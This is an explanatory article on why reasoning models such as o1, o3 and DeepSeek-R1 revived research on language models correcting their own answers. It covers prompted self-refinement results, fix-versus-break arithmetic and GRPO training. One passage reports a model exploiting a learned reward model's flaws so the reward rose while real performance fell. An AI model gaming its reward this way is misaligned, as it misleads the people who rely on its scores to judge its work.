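# Why reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 renewed interest in self-refinement from internal feedback

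## What intrinsic self-refinement is and why the question came back

In intrinsic self-refinement, a language model checks and revises its own answer to improve it, without outside feedback such as a grade, the result of running code or a looked-up fact. In 2023 researchers tried to get models to do this through instructions alone. They mostly failed on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where the models overlooked their errors and sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones. Interest returned in 2024 and 2025, when OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 began to check and revise their reasoning partway through without being told to, after training that mainly rewarded correct final answers. Researchers then asked whether this self-correction was real, whether the training had created it or drawn out an existing ability, and whether models could be trained for it directly.

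### Models that reason before they answer

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a small piece of text, from the text so far. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual way of building one. Developers first pretrain the network on a large body of unlabelled text to produce a generalist predictor, called a base model. They then fine-tune it on example questions and answers and adjust it to users' preferences. After that, people steer the model with prompts, which don't change its weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned). The 2023 attempts at self-refinement worked at this last stage, by changing only the prompts.

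A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The model predicts each step from the text so far, including the earlier steps, so it can use more computation on a harder problem by writing more of them. It can also correct a mistake along the way, but only by adding text, because it cannot erase tokens it has already written.

A reasoning model is a language model that has learned, mostly through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought, called a trace, before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The reward is verifiable when a rule computes it, for instance by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running a program against tests. DeepSeek used only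 rules of this kind for R1-Zero, the experimental forerunner of R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, reports that the rules covered answer matching, code execution and output format. None of them rewarded checking itself, but R1-Zero's traces still came to contain reflections, which are passages that re-examine earlier work, whether or not they change anything.

### From Self-Refine to R1

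Modern work on self-refinement began in March 2023 with *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which one model drafted, critiqued and rewrote its own output. This worked well on dialogue and code but barely helped on mathematics. That October, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) named the case where a model relies only on its own abilities "intrinsic self-correction" and found that it usually lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks.

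OpenAI released an early version of o1 on 12 September 2024. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), described reinforcement learning on the chain of thought and reported that the model "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes". On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74 percent with a single attempt per problem, compared with 12 percent for the company's previous model, GPT-4o. Accuracy rose with more training and with more time spent thinking.

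DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which described the model's training in some detail. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025. In September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the journal version of the DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. By late 2026, o3 is no longer available in ChatGPT, and the leading models are normally reasoning models.

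Researchers who returned to self-refinement in 2025 often cited these releases as their reason. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave two motives for *RefineBench*, a test of whether models can improve their own responses. The practical motive was that users asked for some kind of refinement in about a tenth of some 159,000 real ChatGPT queries. The other was that new models showed "self-reflection patterns in their chains-of-thought", which left it unclear whether the earlier negative findings still held. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) took the releases of o1, R1 and similar models as a sign of "a growing interest" in self-evaluation within one uninterrupted response. They contrasted this with the 2023 procedure, in which the model generates, critiques and corrects in separate turns.

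Other work began from R1's so-called aha moment, the point in training when the model began to reconsider its reasoning in human-sounding language. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) called the emergent self-reflection "a key finding that needs further research". *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) also started from this episode, but noted a report of reflection at "epoch 0", before reinforcement learning had changed the model. Authors use introductions to justify their work, so these statements are poor evidence of how widespread the interest was, but better evidence of what caused it.

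### Three places where feedback can be internal

Internal feedback is any signal from the model itself about the quality of an answer. It may be a written critique, the model's confidence, or its hidden activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. External feedback comes from another source, such as an answer key, a test run, a tool, a person or another model. Researchers have used "self-correction" for several arrangements of the two, and much of the apparent disagreement in the literature comes from reading results about one arrangement as results about another.

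In one problem used by Silver and colleagues, Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for overtime, and she works 45 hours this week. The experimenters gave Llama 3.3 70B a half-written solution with a planted error, an overtime factor of 1.5, which made the overtime rate $15. As it continued the solution, the model wrote that the problem gives 1.2 and changed the rate to $12, which leads to the correct total of $460. This is within-trace correction, in which the model finds and fixes an error before giving a final answer.

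If the model had instead given $475 as its final answer and a user had then asked it to check again, any correction would have been finished-answer revision, which happens in a new turn with the earlier answer included in the input. Prompted refinement, the method of 2023, repeats such turns, with the model instructed to critique and rewrite its answer.

Internal feedback can also serve as the reward during training. Suppose there is no answer key for the problem about Eliza's wages. The model solves it many times, and the training procedure rewards the solutions that agree with its most common answer, or those that the model itself rates highly. Because these rewards change the model's weights, training can reinforce an error that the model makes consistently.

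Reasoning models such as R1 use internal feedback when they answer, but their training did not depend on it. DeepSeek trained R1 using rules that checked answers against known solutions, and a later stage added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. OpenAI has disclosed less. OpenAI (2025) states that its o-series models learned through large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but does not specify the reward. OpenAI's accounts of o1 and o3 do not describe a model grading its own work. R1 does not prove that a model can improve without outside knowledge of right and wrong, because its training relied on known solutions.

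o3 complicates this further because it can search the web and run Python code in the middle of its chain of thought. When it corrects itself because a program returned an unexpected number, the feedback is external even though the correction happens inside the trace. Only the corrections it makes without tools count as intrinsic.

### The arithmetic of revision

Whether revision pays depends on three numbers. Let a be the accuracy before revision. Let f be the fix rate, the share of wrong answers that the revision turns right, and b the break rate, the share of right answers that it turns wrong. After one round the correct answers consist of those that survived and those that the model repaired:

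new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a leaves a change of (1 − a)f − ab, so revision helps only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), the ratio of right answers to wrong ones at the start. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that this requirement rises steeply with accuracy. At 75 percent accuracy, the fix rate must be more than three times the break rate, and at 95 percent, more than nineteen times. A model that starts at 95 percent and breaks more than one in nineteen of its right answers will lose accuracy even if it fixes every error.

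If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then revises its answers with a fix rate of 10 percent and a break rate of 5 percent, it corrects 2 of the 20 wrong answers and spoils 4 of the 80 right ones. Accuracy falls to 78 percent, even though the model is twice as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to break a given right one. For accuracy to rise, it would have to be more than four times as likely. With the same rates, a model that started at 50 percent would rise to 52.5 percent.

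Real measurements show the same effect. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) counted fixes and breaks in open-weight models on tests including BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and GSM8K (school word problems). The table compares three of these cases with the invented one. The second-to-last column gives the value that f/b must exceed.

| Case | Accuracy before | Fix rate | Break rate | f/b | Needed | Change in points |
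|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 2.0 | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their errors. The smaller one was over three times as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one, but it still gained 25 points because it had so few right answers to begin with. The larger one corrected 122 wrong answers but changed 159 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a small model trained to imitate R1's output, started with almost the same accuracy as the worked example and gained because it corrected far more errors. Zhang's cases do not all use the same procedure, so they are more useful for illustrating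 the arithmetic than for ranking the models.

We therefore can't learn much from a change in accuracy alone about how many answers a model fixed or broke. In one of the experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after a round of self-correction. Reitich calculates that only nine answers were initially wrong, so the model must have broken between 8 and 17 correct answers and could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of the wrong ones. Newer models still both fix and break answers. *SIRIS* (2026) tests models on deciding whether a research recommendation still holds despite an error in the simulation behind it. After reviewing its own choices, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 and introduced 10 errors, gaining 12 points. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, gaining one point.

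Repeating the revision does not solve the problem. If the two rates stay constant, each round moves accuracy closer to a fixed limit, f/(f + b), whatever the starting accuracy. This limit is also the break-even point, so revision helps a model that starts below it and hurts one that starts above it. In the worked example, the limit is 10/15, or 67 percent. Accuracy falls from 80 to 78 percent in the first round, then to about 76 and 75, and is about 69 percent after ten rounds. Each round multiplies the distance to the limit by 1 − f − b, here 0.85.

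Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this result in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it on eight models and eight sets of tasks. They estimated the rates from a single round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions closely matched the results. They assumed that the rates stay constant, and checked this, but it may not hold everywhere because models may fix the easy errors first and leave the harder ones. They also used older models that don't produce long reasoning traces, and gave each model only its latest answer in each round. The formula is a reasonable first guess for a reasoning model that has its whole history in context.

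### The gap between generating and judging

Huang and colleagues asked why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer in the first place. The usual reply is that recognising a right answer can be easier than producing one. Boolean satisfiability is the standard example. Finding true-or-false values that make a long logical formula true may take an enormous search, while checking proposed values takes one pass through the formula. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models such problems in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. When the models reviewed their answers, they changed right answers to wrong ones in at most 2.1 percent of all cases. On general reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the figure reached 13.25 percent. Stav and colleagues caution that satisfiability was a single benchmark, so ease of checking may be only part of the explanation.

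Researchers call the difference the generation-verification gap. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap as positive when an answer selected from several attempts is right more often than a single attempt. A perfect judge would succeed whenever at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The probability of that is called pass@k, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The gap therefore measures how much of the improvement from pass@1 to pass@k a model can achieve by judging its own answers.

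*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the gap more generally. A model grades its own answers, then gives more weight to the ones it rates highly or discards the rest. The gap is the average score after this reweighting minus the average score before it. If 64 of 128 sampled answers are right, and the model keeps 80 of which 56 are right, accuracy rises from 50 to 70 percent and the gap is 20 points. The paper also divides the gap by the room left for improvement, because a model that is already 99 percent accurate can gain at most one point. In this example, the gap is 20 of a possible 50 points, or 0.4.

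Their measurements show that a gap can't be assumed in general. Small models such as Llama-2 7B had no gap, or a negative one, under nearly every grading method, although they could solve some of the problems. With some grading methods, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Most models had no useful gap when the task was to retrieve information. *The Future of Facts* (2026) adds that research on self-correction tends to assume the gap exists, that imperfect judges make this assumption fragile, and that models generate better than they verify on some tasks. All of Song and colleagues' main experiments used base models, so they measure the gap before any reasoning training.

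A gap is also not enough for revision to improve accuracy. A model that could always tell right answers from wrong ones would have a break rate of zero, so revising could never lower its accuracy. But its fix rate might also be zero if it couldn't produce better answers to replace the wrong ones.

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) object to self-refinement in principle. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, they argue that a model rereading its own answer receives no new information about the right one, so revision cannot reduce its uncertainty and amounts to generating again. This fits much of what they measured in models. But the people in their experiment received no new information either, and they improved from 83 to 88 percent on average on multiple-choice mathematics questions. The answer to a mathematics problem already follows from the question, so a second attempt can help by doing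 more of the work of deriving it. Only experiments can show whether a given model uses a second attempt this way.

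## Prompted refinement and why it failed on reasoning tasks

In 2023, researchers prompted models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to refine their answers. These models gave a short explanation with their answer or none at all. By mid-2024, a few months before OpenAI released o1, the results suggested that such models needed external feedback to identify their wrong answers on reasoning tasks.

### The Self-Refine loop

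In Madaan and colleagues' loop, the same model responds to three prompts. Each prompt contains a few worked examples that show the model what to return.

The generation prompt pairs example inputs with outputs, and the model returns a first draft. The feedback prompt adds a comment to each example, and the model returns a comment on its own draft. Madaan and colleagues wrote the example comments to be specific (they point to the faulty words or lines) and actionable (they propose a change). The refinement prompt adds an improved version to each example, and the model returns a new draft.

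In one example, the task is to write a function that adds the numbers from 1 to N. The model drafts a loop that adds them one at a time. It then generates feedback that the loop is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better, and rewrites the function to use the formula. The new version goes back into the feedback prompt, while the refinement prompt keeps all earlier drafts and feedback so that the model can avoid repeating mistakes. The process stops after at most four rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a stopping signal, such as a high enough score. The final output is normally the last draft, but for acronyms and dialogue it is the draft that the model itself scored highest.

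Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks. The table gives their results for GPT-4.

| Task | Measure | First output | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | Wins with a model as judge | 25.4% | 74.6% |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | Wins with a model as judge | 3.8% | 36.2% |
| Acronyms for a title | Wins with a model as judge | 30.4% | 56.0% |
| Code readability | Well-named variables | 27.4% | 56.2% |
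| Text using 20 to 30 given concepts | Concepts covered | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| Code optimisation | Programs improved | 27.3% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved | 92.9% | 93.1% |

For the first three tasks, both figures come from the same head-to-head comparisons, so they aren't gains in accuracy. In dialogue, the judge preferred the refined reply about three times in four. Human annotators also favored refinement, preferring GPT-4's refined reply in 54 of 100 cases and its first reply in 16, and seeing no difference in the other 30. A judge can also prefer an output for reasons other than doing the task correctly. When GPT-3.5 had to make reviews negative, refinement mostly made them more vivid. A standard classifier rated 92 percent of its first attempts as negative, compared with 93.6 percent after refinement.

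GPT-3.5's mathematics score stayed at 64.1 percent after refinement, so the poor result is not only due to GPT-4 having little room to improve. Madaan and colleagues traced the problem to the feedback, because ChatGPT's comment was "everything looks good" in 94 percent of cases. Its first answers were wrong on a quarter of the problems, so it must have approved most of its errors. The researchers also inspected 35 failed refinements in mathematics and code optimisation. The feedback misplaced the error in 33 percent of these and proposed a bad fix in 61 percent. The model received good feedback but carried it out badly in only 6 percent.

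GPT-3.5's score rose to 68.9 percent when the loop used an answer key to identify wrong solutions. According to an appendix, the correct label determines when the mathematics loop moves on. The appendix does not limit this to the answer-key experiment, so it is unclear whether even the tiny gains in the main results were achieved without outside help.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) reported much larger gains on question answering, but with an outside signal. The system attempts a task, writes a note about what went wrong if it fails, and includes up to three such notes in the prompt for the next attempt. The model writes the notes, but it often doesn't decide whether it has failed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the system compared each answer with the correct one and retried only the failures, and accuracy rose by 20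 points. In AlfWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, a hand-written rule triggered reflection when the agent took more than 30 actions or kept repeating an action with the same result. In a variant, a language model made that judgment instead. For programming, the model wrote its own tests, but an interpreter ran them, so the results were still an outside signal.

### Taking away the answer key

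Huang and colleagues chose three tests on which earlier researchers had reported large gains with an answer key, and measured the results without one. The tests were GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge with five answer options) and HotpotQA, which the models answered without access to the articles. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 GSM8K and 1,221 CommonSenseQA questions, while the other models answered random samples of 200. The HotpotQA set had 100 questions. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and then answered again using its review, for up to two rounds.

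| Model | Test | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | HotpotQA | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4 | HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
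| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% | – |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | – |
| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% | – |

Without the answer key, no model scored higher after refinement than before. Some of the drops are too small to mean much, since one percentage point on a sample of 200 is two questions. But GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA and Llama-2's drops on both tests are far too large to be chance.

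The last column shows what happened when the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the key. Right answers were never revised, so accuracy could not fall. On a multiple-choice test, each rejected answer also leaves fewer options to choose from. GPT-3.5 got 24.2 percent of the CommonSenseQA questions wrong at first. Random guessing among the four remaining options, without repeats, would correct half of these within two tries. That alone would raise accuracy to about 88 percent, close to the 89.7 percent the model reached. The gain on GSM8K is harder to explain by guessing, but it still depends on knowing which problems to retry.

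Huang and colleagues also asked whether majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen, would make better use of the extra computation. They compared voting with multi-agent debate, where three copies of GPT-3.5 read one another's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a single answer scored 76.7 percent. With six responses, debate scored 83.2 percent and voting 85.3. With nine, debate scored 83.0 and voting 88.2. Much of the apparent correction in debate could therefore come from having several answers to choose from.

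That experiment did not include the loop in which a model reviews its own answers. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested both self-correction and voting on GPT-3.5 with problems such as addition in base 9. Self-correction cut accuracy from 46.4 to 24.3 percent, while voting raised it to 61.5 percent.

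### Where the earlier gains came from

If self-correction did not work, something else had to explain the positive results. In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature up to May 2024 and checked, for each result, whether the first answer was the best the system could give. By their standard, a fair test gives the first attempt every instruction and tool available to the revision that could also improve the first answer.

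Several studies of self-refinement used an answer key, so their results can't show how a system would perform in practice, where no key is available. Reflexion used one on HotpotQA. RCI, a 2023 method for computer tasks and question answering, also used one, so it never revised an answer that was already right.

Other studies gave the model a weak first prompt. In the revision step of Constitutional AI, a 2022 method for making models less harmful, the model removed harmful content that the first prompt didn't tell it to avoid. Kamoi and colleagues also put Self-Refine in this group. For dialogue, its generation prompt describes the desired traits of a reply, but under "interesting" it reads "The response is not interesting". One of its example replies is "That's just the way it is." The refinement prompt presents the same reply as a poor one, scoring 17 out of 30, and shows how to improve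 it.

Huang and colleagues measured how much such a flaw can matter in a task that requires writing text with 20 to 30 given concepts. The original first prompt did not clearly say to use all of them, and Madaan and colleagues had reported that refinement raised ChatGPT's coverage from 44 to 67 percent. When Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction, the first attempt covered 81.8 percent of the concepts, and running the refinement loop afterward reduced coverage to 75.1 percent. Some of the gains outside mathematics therefore came from later giving the model an instruction that should have been in the first prompt. A user who thinks of a requirement only after seeing a draft can still benefit from revision, but that benefit is not evidence that the model found its own mistake.

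The remaining successes used outside tools. Kamoi and colleagues accepted those with a code interpreter as real improvements, because an interpreter cannot easily help until there is some code to run. They were more sceptical of systems that searched the web only while revising. Such a system could have searched before its first answer, so comparing its first and revised answers doesn't separate the effect of revision from that of search.

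After setting these cases aside, Kamoi and colleagues found no major study in which prompted self-feedback worked on general tasks, though they did find exceptions where checking is unusually easy. For example, a model that lists politicians born in New York can check each name with a separate question, which is easier than producing the whole list. They also found that training could teach models to correct themselves, but many methods needed more than 100,000 examples of feedback. SCoRe, which came later in 2024, instead used reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts.

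### Why the model made its answers worse

Kamoi and colleagues concluded that feedback is the main limit on self-refinement, since models revise well when they receive reliable comments. If a model cannot find its errors, it will approve wrong answers, as ChatGPT did in the Self-Refine experiments. This explains why models fix few of their wrong answers, but not why they would give up a right one.

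The request for a review may explain the failure. In their GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 experiments, Huang and colleagues mainly used the prompt "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer." They then told the model to improve its answer based on the problems it had found, which implied that there were some. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, give an example in which GPT-3.5 correctly answered that one can find a snake in tall grass in a field. After being told to find problems, it remarked that snakes also live in forests and changed its answer to "tropical forest". Huang and colleagues had suspected that the prompt could cause such changes, because the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look relevant to the question.

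They also argued more generally that if the first prompt is well designed, the first answer should already be close to the best the model can give for that prompt. The critique adds text but no new facts, so it may only pull the model away from that answer. This fits the experiment in which refinement helped only while it supplied an instruction missing from the first prompt. But the argument is too strong as a complete account because a second attempt can do more of the reasoning, an objection that also applies to the similar argument by Tao and colleagues. Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, still call self-critique circular when the critic tends to miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer, although in tests from 2026 revision helped some newer models and hurt others.

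The three explanations are compatible. Models that fail to see their errors fix few of them, a leading request makes models change more correct answers to wrong ones, and even a careful review can achieve only so much when the critique adds no new information.

### The dispute over wording and temperature

Liu and colleagues argued that Huang and colleagues' results came from leading prompts and from the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. If a model gives a 70 percent probability to the verdict that its answer is right, it will reach the opposite verdict 30 percent of the time at temperature 1, about 16 percent of the time at temperature 0.5, and never at temperature 0. Liu and colleagues argued that randomness does the most damage when the model states its verdict before its reasons,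 as GPT-3.5 tended to do.

Their neutral prompt asked the model to check whether the response was the most appropriate answer and then answer the original question again. At temperature 0, all four of their main models gained on average over six tests, by 1.1 points for GPT-3.5, 0.6 for GPT-4, 0.9 for Mistral 7B and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B. With the "find problems" prompt, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama lost between 6 and 12 points, although Mistral gained slightly.

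Their experiments with GPT-3.5 on CommonSenseQA let us separate the two causes. The table shows how many points accuracy changed after self-correction.

| Prompt | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Find problems" | −7.6 | −8.8 |
| Neutral | +0.1 | −1.9 |

Changing the wording changes accuracy by about seven points here, and changing the temperature by one or two. Temperature can't explain Huang and colleagues' results in general, because they ran GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature 0 and both still lost accuracy. They also tried milder wording on these models, including "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation." After two rounds, GPT-4-Turbo was only one question in 200 below its starting point on each test, which supports Liu and colleagues. But Llama-2 still fell from 62 to 41.5 percent on GSM8K, so leading prompts don't fully explain the losses.

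Liu and colleagues' counts suggest that neutral wording mainly stops a model from changing its answers, rather than helping it find errors. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 changed 149 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 32 wrong ones when given the leading prompt. With the neutral prompt, it changed 11 right answers to wrong ones and corrected 12 of 294 wrong answers. On GSM8K, it lost no right answers with the neutral prompt but corrected only 4 of 295 wrong ones. It did better there with the leading prompt, correcting 17 answers and losing 9.

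Some of the larger gains have other likely explanations. GPT-3.5 got 38 more questions right across the six tests, 16 of them on the 100 HotpotQA questions. GPT-4 improved from 81 to 84.5 percent on CommonSenseQA in one run, but its first answers at slightly higher temperatures already scored between 84.5 and 86.5 percent. Liu and colleagues also reported a rise from 74.5 to 88.6 percent on GSM8K for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The 3-billion-parameter version scored 85.2 percent on its first attempt, so something probably went wrong with the larger model's first answers.

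Liu and colleagues showed that a leading prompt can cause much of the damage, but their results are much weaker evidence that models can usefully self-correct. On GSM8K, their procedure used three calls to GPT-3.5 and raised accuracy from 77.6 to 77.9 percent. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote over three answers from an earlier version of GPT-3.5 raised accuracy from 76.7 to 82.5 percent.

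## How rewarding correct answers produces self-correction inside the trace

OpenAI credited reinforcement learning with teaching o1 to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones, and switch approach when the current one isn't working. On Codeforces, a website for programming contests, o1 reached a rating of 1,673, compared with 808 for GPT-4o.

OpenAI did not disclose o1's training data, reward or algorithm. It also hid the raw traces from users and showed them a model-generated summary. Its reasons included competitive advantage and the hope of monitoring a chain of thought that it had not trained to please users. Outsiders could therefore see o1's corrections only in the few traces that OpenAI published. *o1 a technical primer* tries to reconstruct the method from the wording of the announcement, but concedes that "we don't know exactly how o1 works".

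DeepSeek published much more about R1-Zero, so most of what we know about this kind of training comes from that model.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3 Base, which has 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active per token, and applied reinforcement learning without the usual fine-tuning on worked examples first. In the supplement to the journal paper, Guo and colleagues argue that solutions written by people often leave out reflection and verification, so a model that imitates them may never learn to do either.

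Each training question came inside a short template. It described a conversation in which an assistant reasons and then answers, with one pair of markers around the reasoning and another around the answer. The template included no instruction to check anything.

DeepSeek's reasoning questions covered mathematics, programming, science and logic, and all had answers that a program could grade. The mathematics set had 26,000 problems, but none asked for a proof because proofs are hard to check automatically.

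At each training step, the model generated 16 outputs for each of 32 questions. For a mathematics problem, the accuracy reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The format reward, given for putting the reasoning between the correct markers, had the same weight as the accuracy reward. Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million outputs.

DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model, a neural network that scores outputs, for these questions because Guo and colleagues had found that during long training a model learns to exploit such a network's flaws. For example, when they used a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. They had also tried scoring each reasoning step, but found it hard to define a step and to determine whether it was correct.

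### The GRPO objective

The algorithm that turned these rewards into changes in the weights is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. DeepSeek had introduced it a year earlier in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Training adjusts the model to increase this quantity:

J(θ) = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βDᵢ ) ]

Three of its parts have formulas of their own:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all G rewards) / (standard deviation of all G rewards)

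ρᵢ = π_θ(oᵢ) / π_old(oᵢ)

Dᵢ = π_ref(oᵢ)/π_θ(oᵢ) − log(π_ref(oᵢ)/π_θ(oᵢ)) − 1

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's weights |
| E | The average over training questions and sampled outputs |
| G | The number of outputs per question, here 16 |
| oᵢ | Output number i, with its trace and its answer |
| rᵢ | The reward for that output |
| Aᵢ | The advantage, or how much better the output did than the others for the same question |
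| π_θ(oᵢ) | The probability that the current model gives to the output |
| π_old(oᵢ) | The probability under the slightly older version that generated it |
| π_ref(oᵢ) | The probability under a reference copy of the model |
| ρᵢ | How much more likely the output has become since the model generated it |
| ε | How far ρᵢ may move before clipping takes effect |
| Dᵢ | A penalty for drifting away from the reference copy |
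| β | The weight of that penalty, here 0.001 |

The product ρᵢAᵢ largely determines how training changes the probability of each output. The advantage Aᵢ is positive for outputs that did better than average and negative for those that did worse, so training increases J by making the better outputs more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The ratio ρᵢ is needed because the model changes while it is learning from old outputs. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time, split them into 16 batches, and updated the model once on each. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times since it generated the outputs.

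Clipping stops a few outputs from changing the model too much. Once a good output is 1 + ε times as likely as before, making it even more likely brings no gain. DeepSeek set ε to 10 for the first reinforcement stage of R1, so the limit applied only when an output became 11 times as likely as before.

The drift penalty was also weak. If the current model gives an output twice the probability that the reference copy does, Dᵢ is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19, and multiplying by β reduces this to about 0.0002. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps. The model's writing could therefore change greatly over training.

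GRPO simplifies proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial output. Guo and colleagues note that reflection makes this prediction harder, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. GRPO avoids the prediction by comparing finished outputs with one another. PPO also usually applies its drift penalty at every token, which can discourage long outputs.

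### How a correct answer reinforces a check

Suppose 4 of the 16 outputs for a question are right and all 16 have the correct format. The format reward is then the same for every output, so it cancels when we subtract the mean. The accuracy rewards are four ones and twelve zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right output has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58.

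The advantages depend on how many of the outputs are right:

| Right outputs out of 16 | Advantage of each right output | Advantage of each wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

A single success on a hard question therefore has a large effect. If all 16 outputs are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. The base model must solve a problem occasionally before training can help. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 has only a 1.6 percent chance of containing a right answer. This may partly explain why DeepSeek's early experiments with smaller models failed. Those models also began to repeat themselves as their outputs grew longer.

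The advantage applies to the whole output, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) points out that it is the same for every token. An output's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so making the output more likely generally means making its tokens more likely, given the text before them.

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 398, then writes "wait, let me check", gets 408 and goes on to the right final answer. This trace receives the same reward as one that got 408 at once. The training update makes the check and the corrected number more likely, but also the original mistake.

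In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers*, Subbarao Kambhampati points out that such training rewards every token that led to a correct answer, including those in tangents and dead ends. Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who refereed the journal paper, thinks it strange to reward only the outcome and then conclude that the model has learned something about the process.

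Part of the answer is that training averages over many traces. In the group with 4 right outputs, if a certain kind of check appears in 3 of the 4 right outputs and 3 of the 12 wrong ones, the advantages sum to 3 × 1.73 − 3 × 0.58 = +3.46, so training makes the check more common. If it appears in 1 right output and 3 wrong ones, which is a quarter of each, the effects cancel. If it appears in 1 right output and 6 wrong ones, the sum is −1.73 and the check becomes rarer. This simplifies the real update, because the effect on a phrase also depends on its context, but it explains how a reward for final answers can favor checking. The slip in the multiplication should still become rarer, because slips are more common in wrong outputs.

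The same calculation supports part of Kambhampati's objection. Training reinforces a check that occurs more often in right outputs than in wrong ones, even if the check isn't the reason they are right. It can therefore reinforce reflection that merely confirms correct work, so we can't infer how often reflection repairs an error from the amount of it in a trace.

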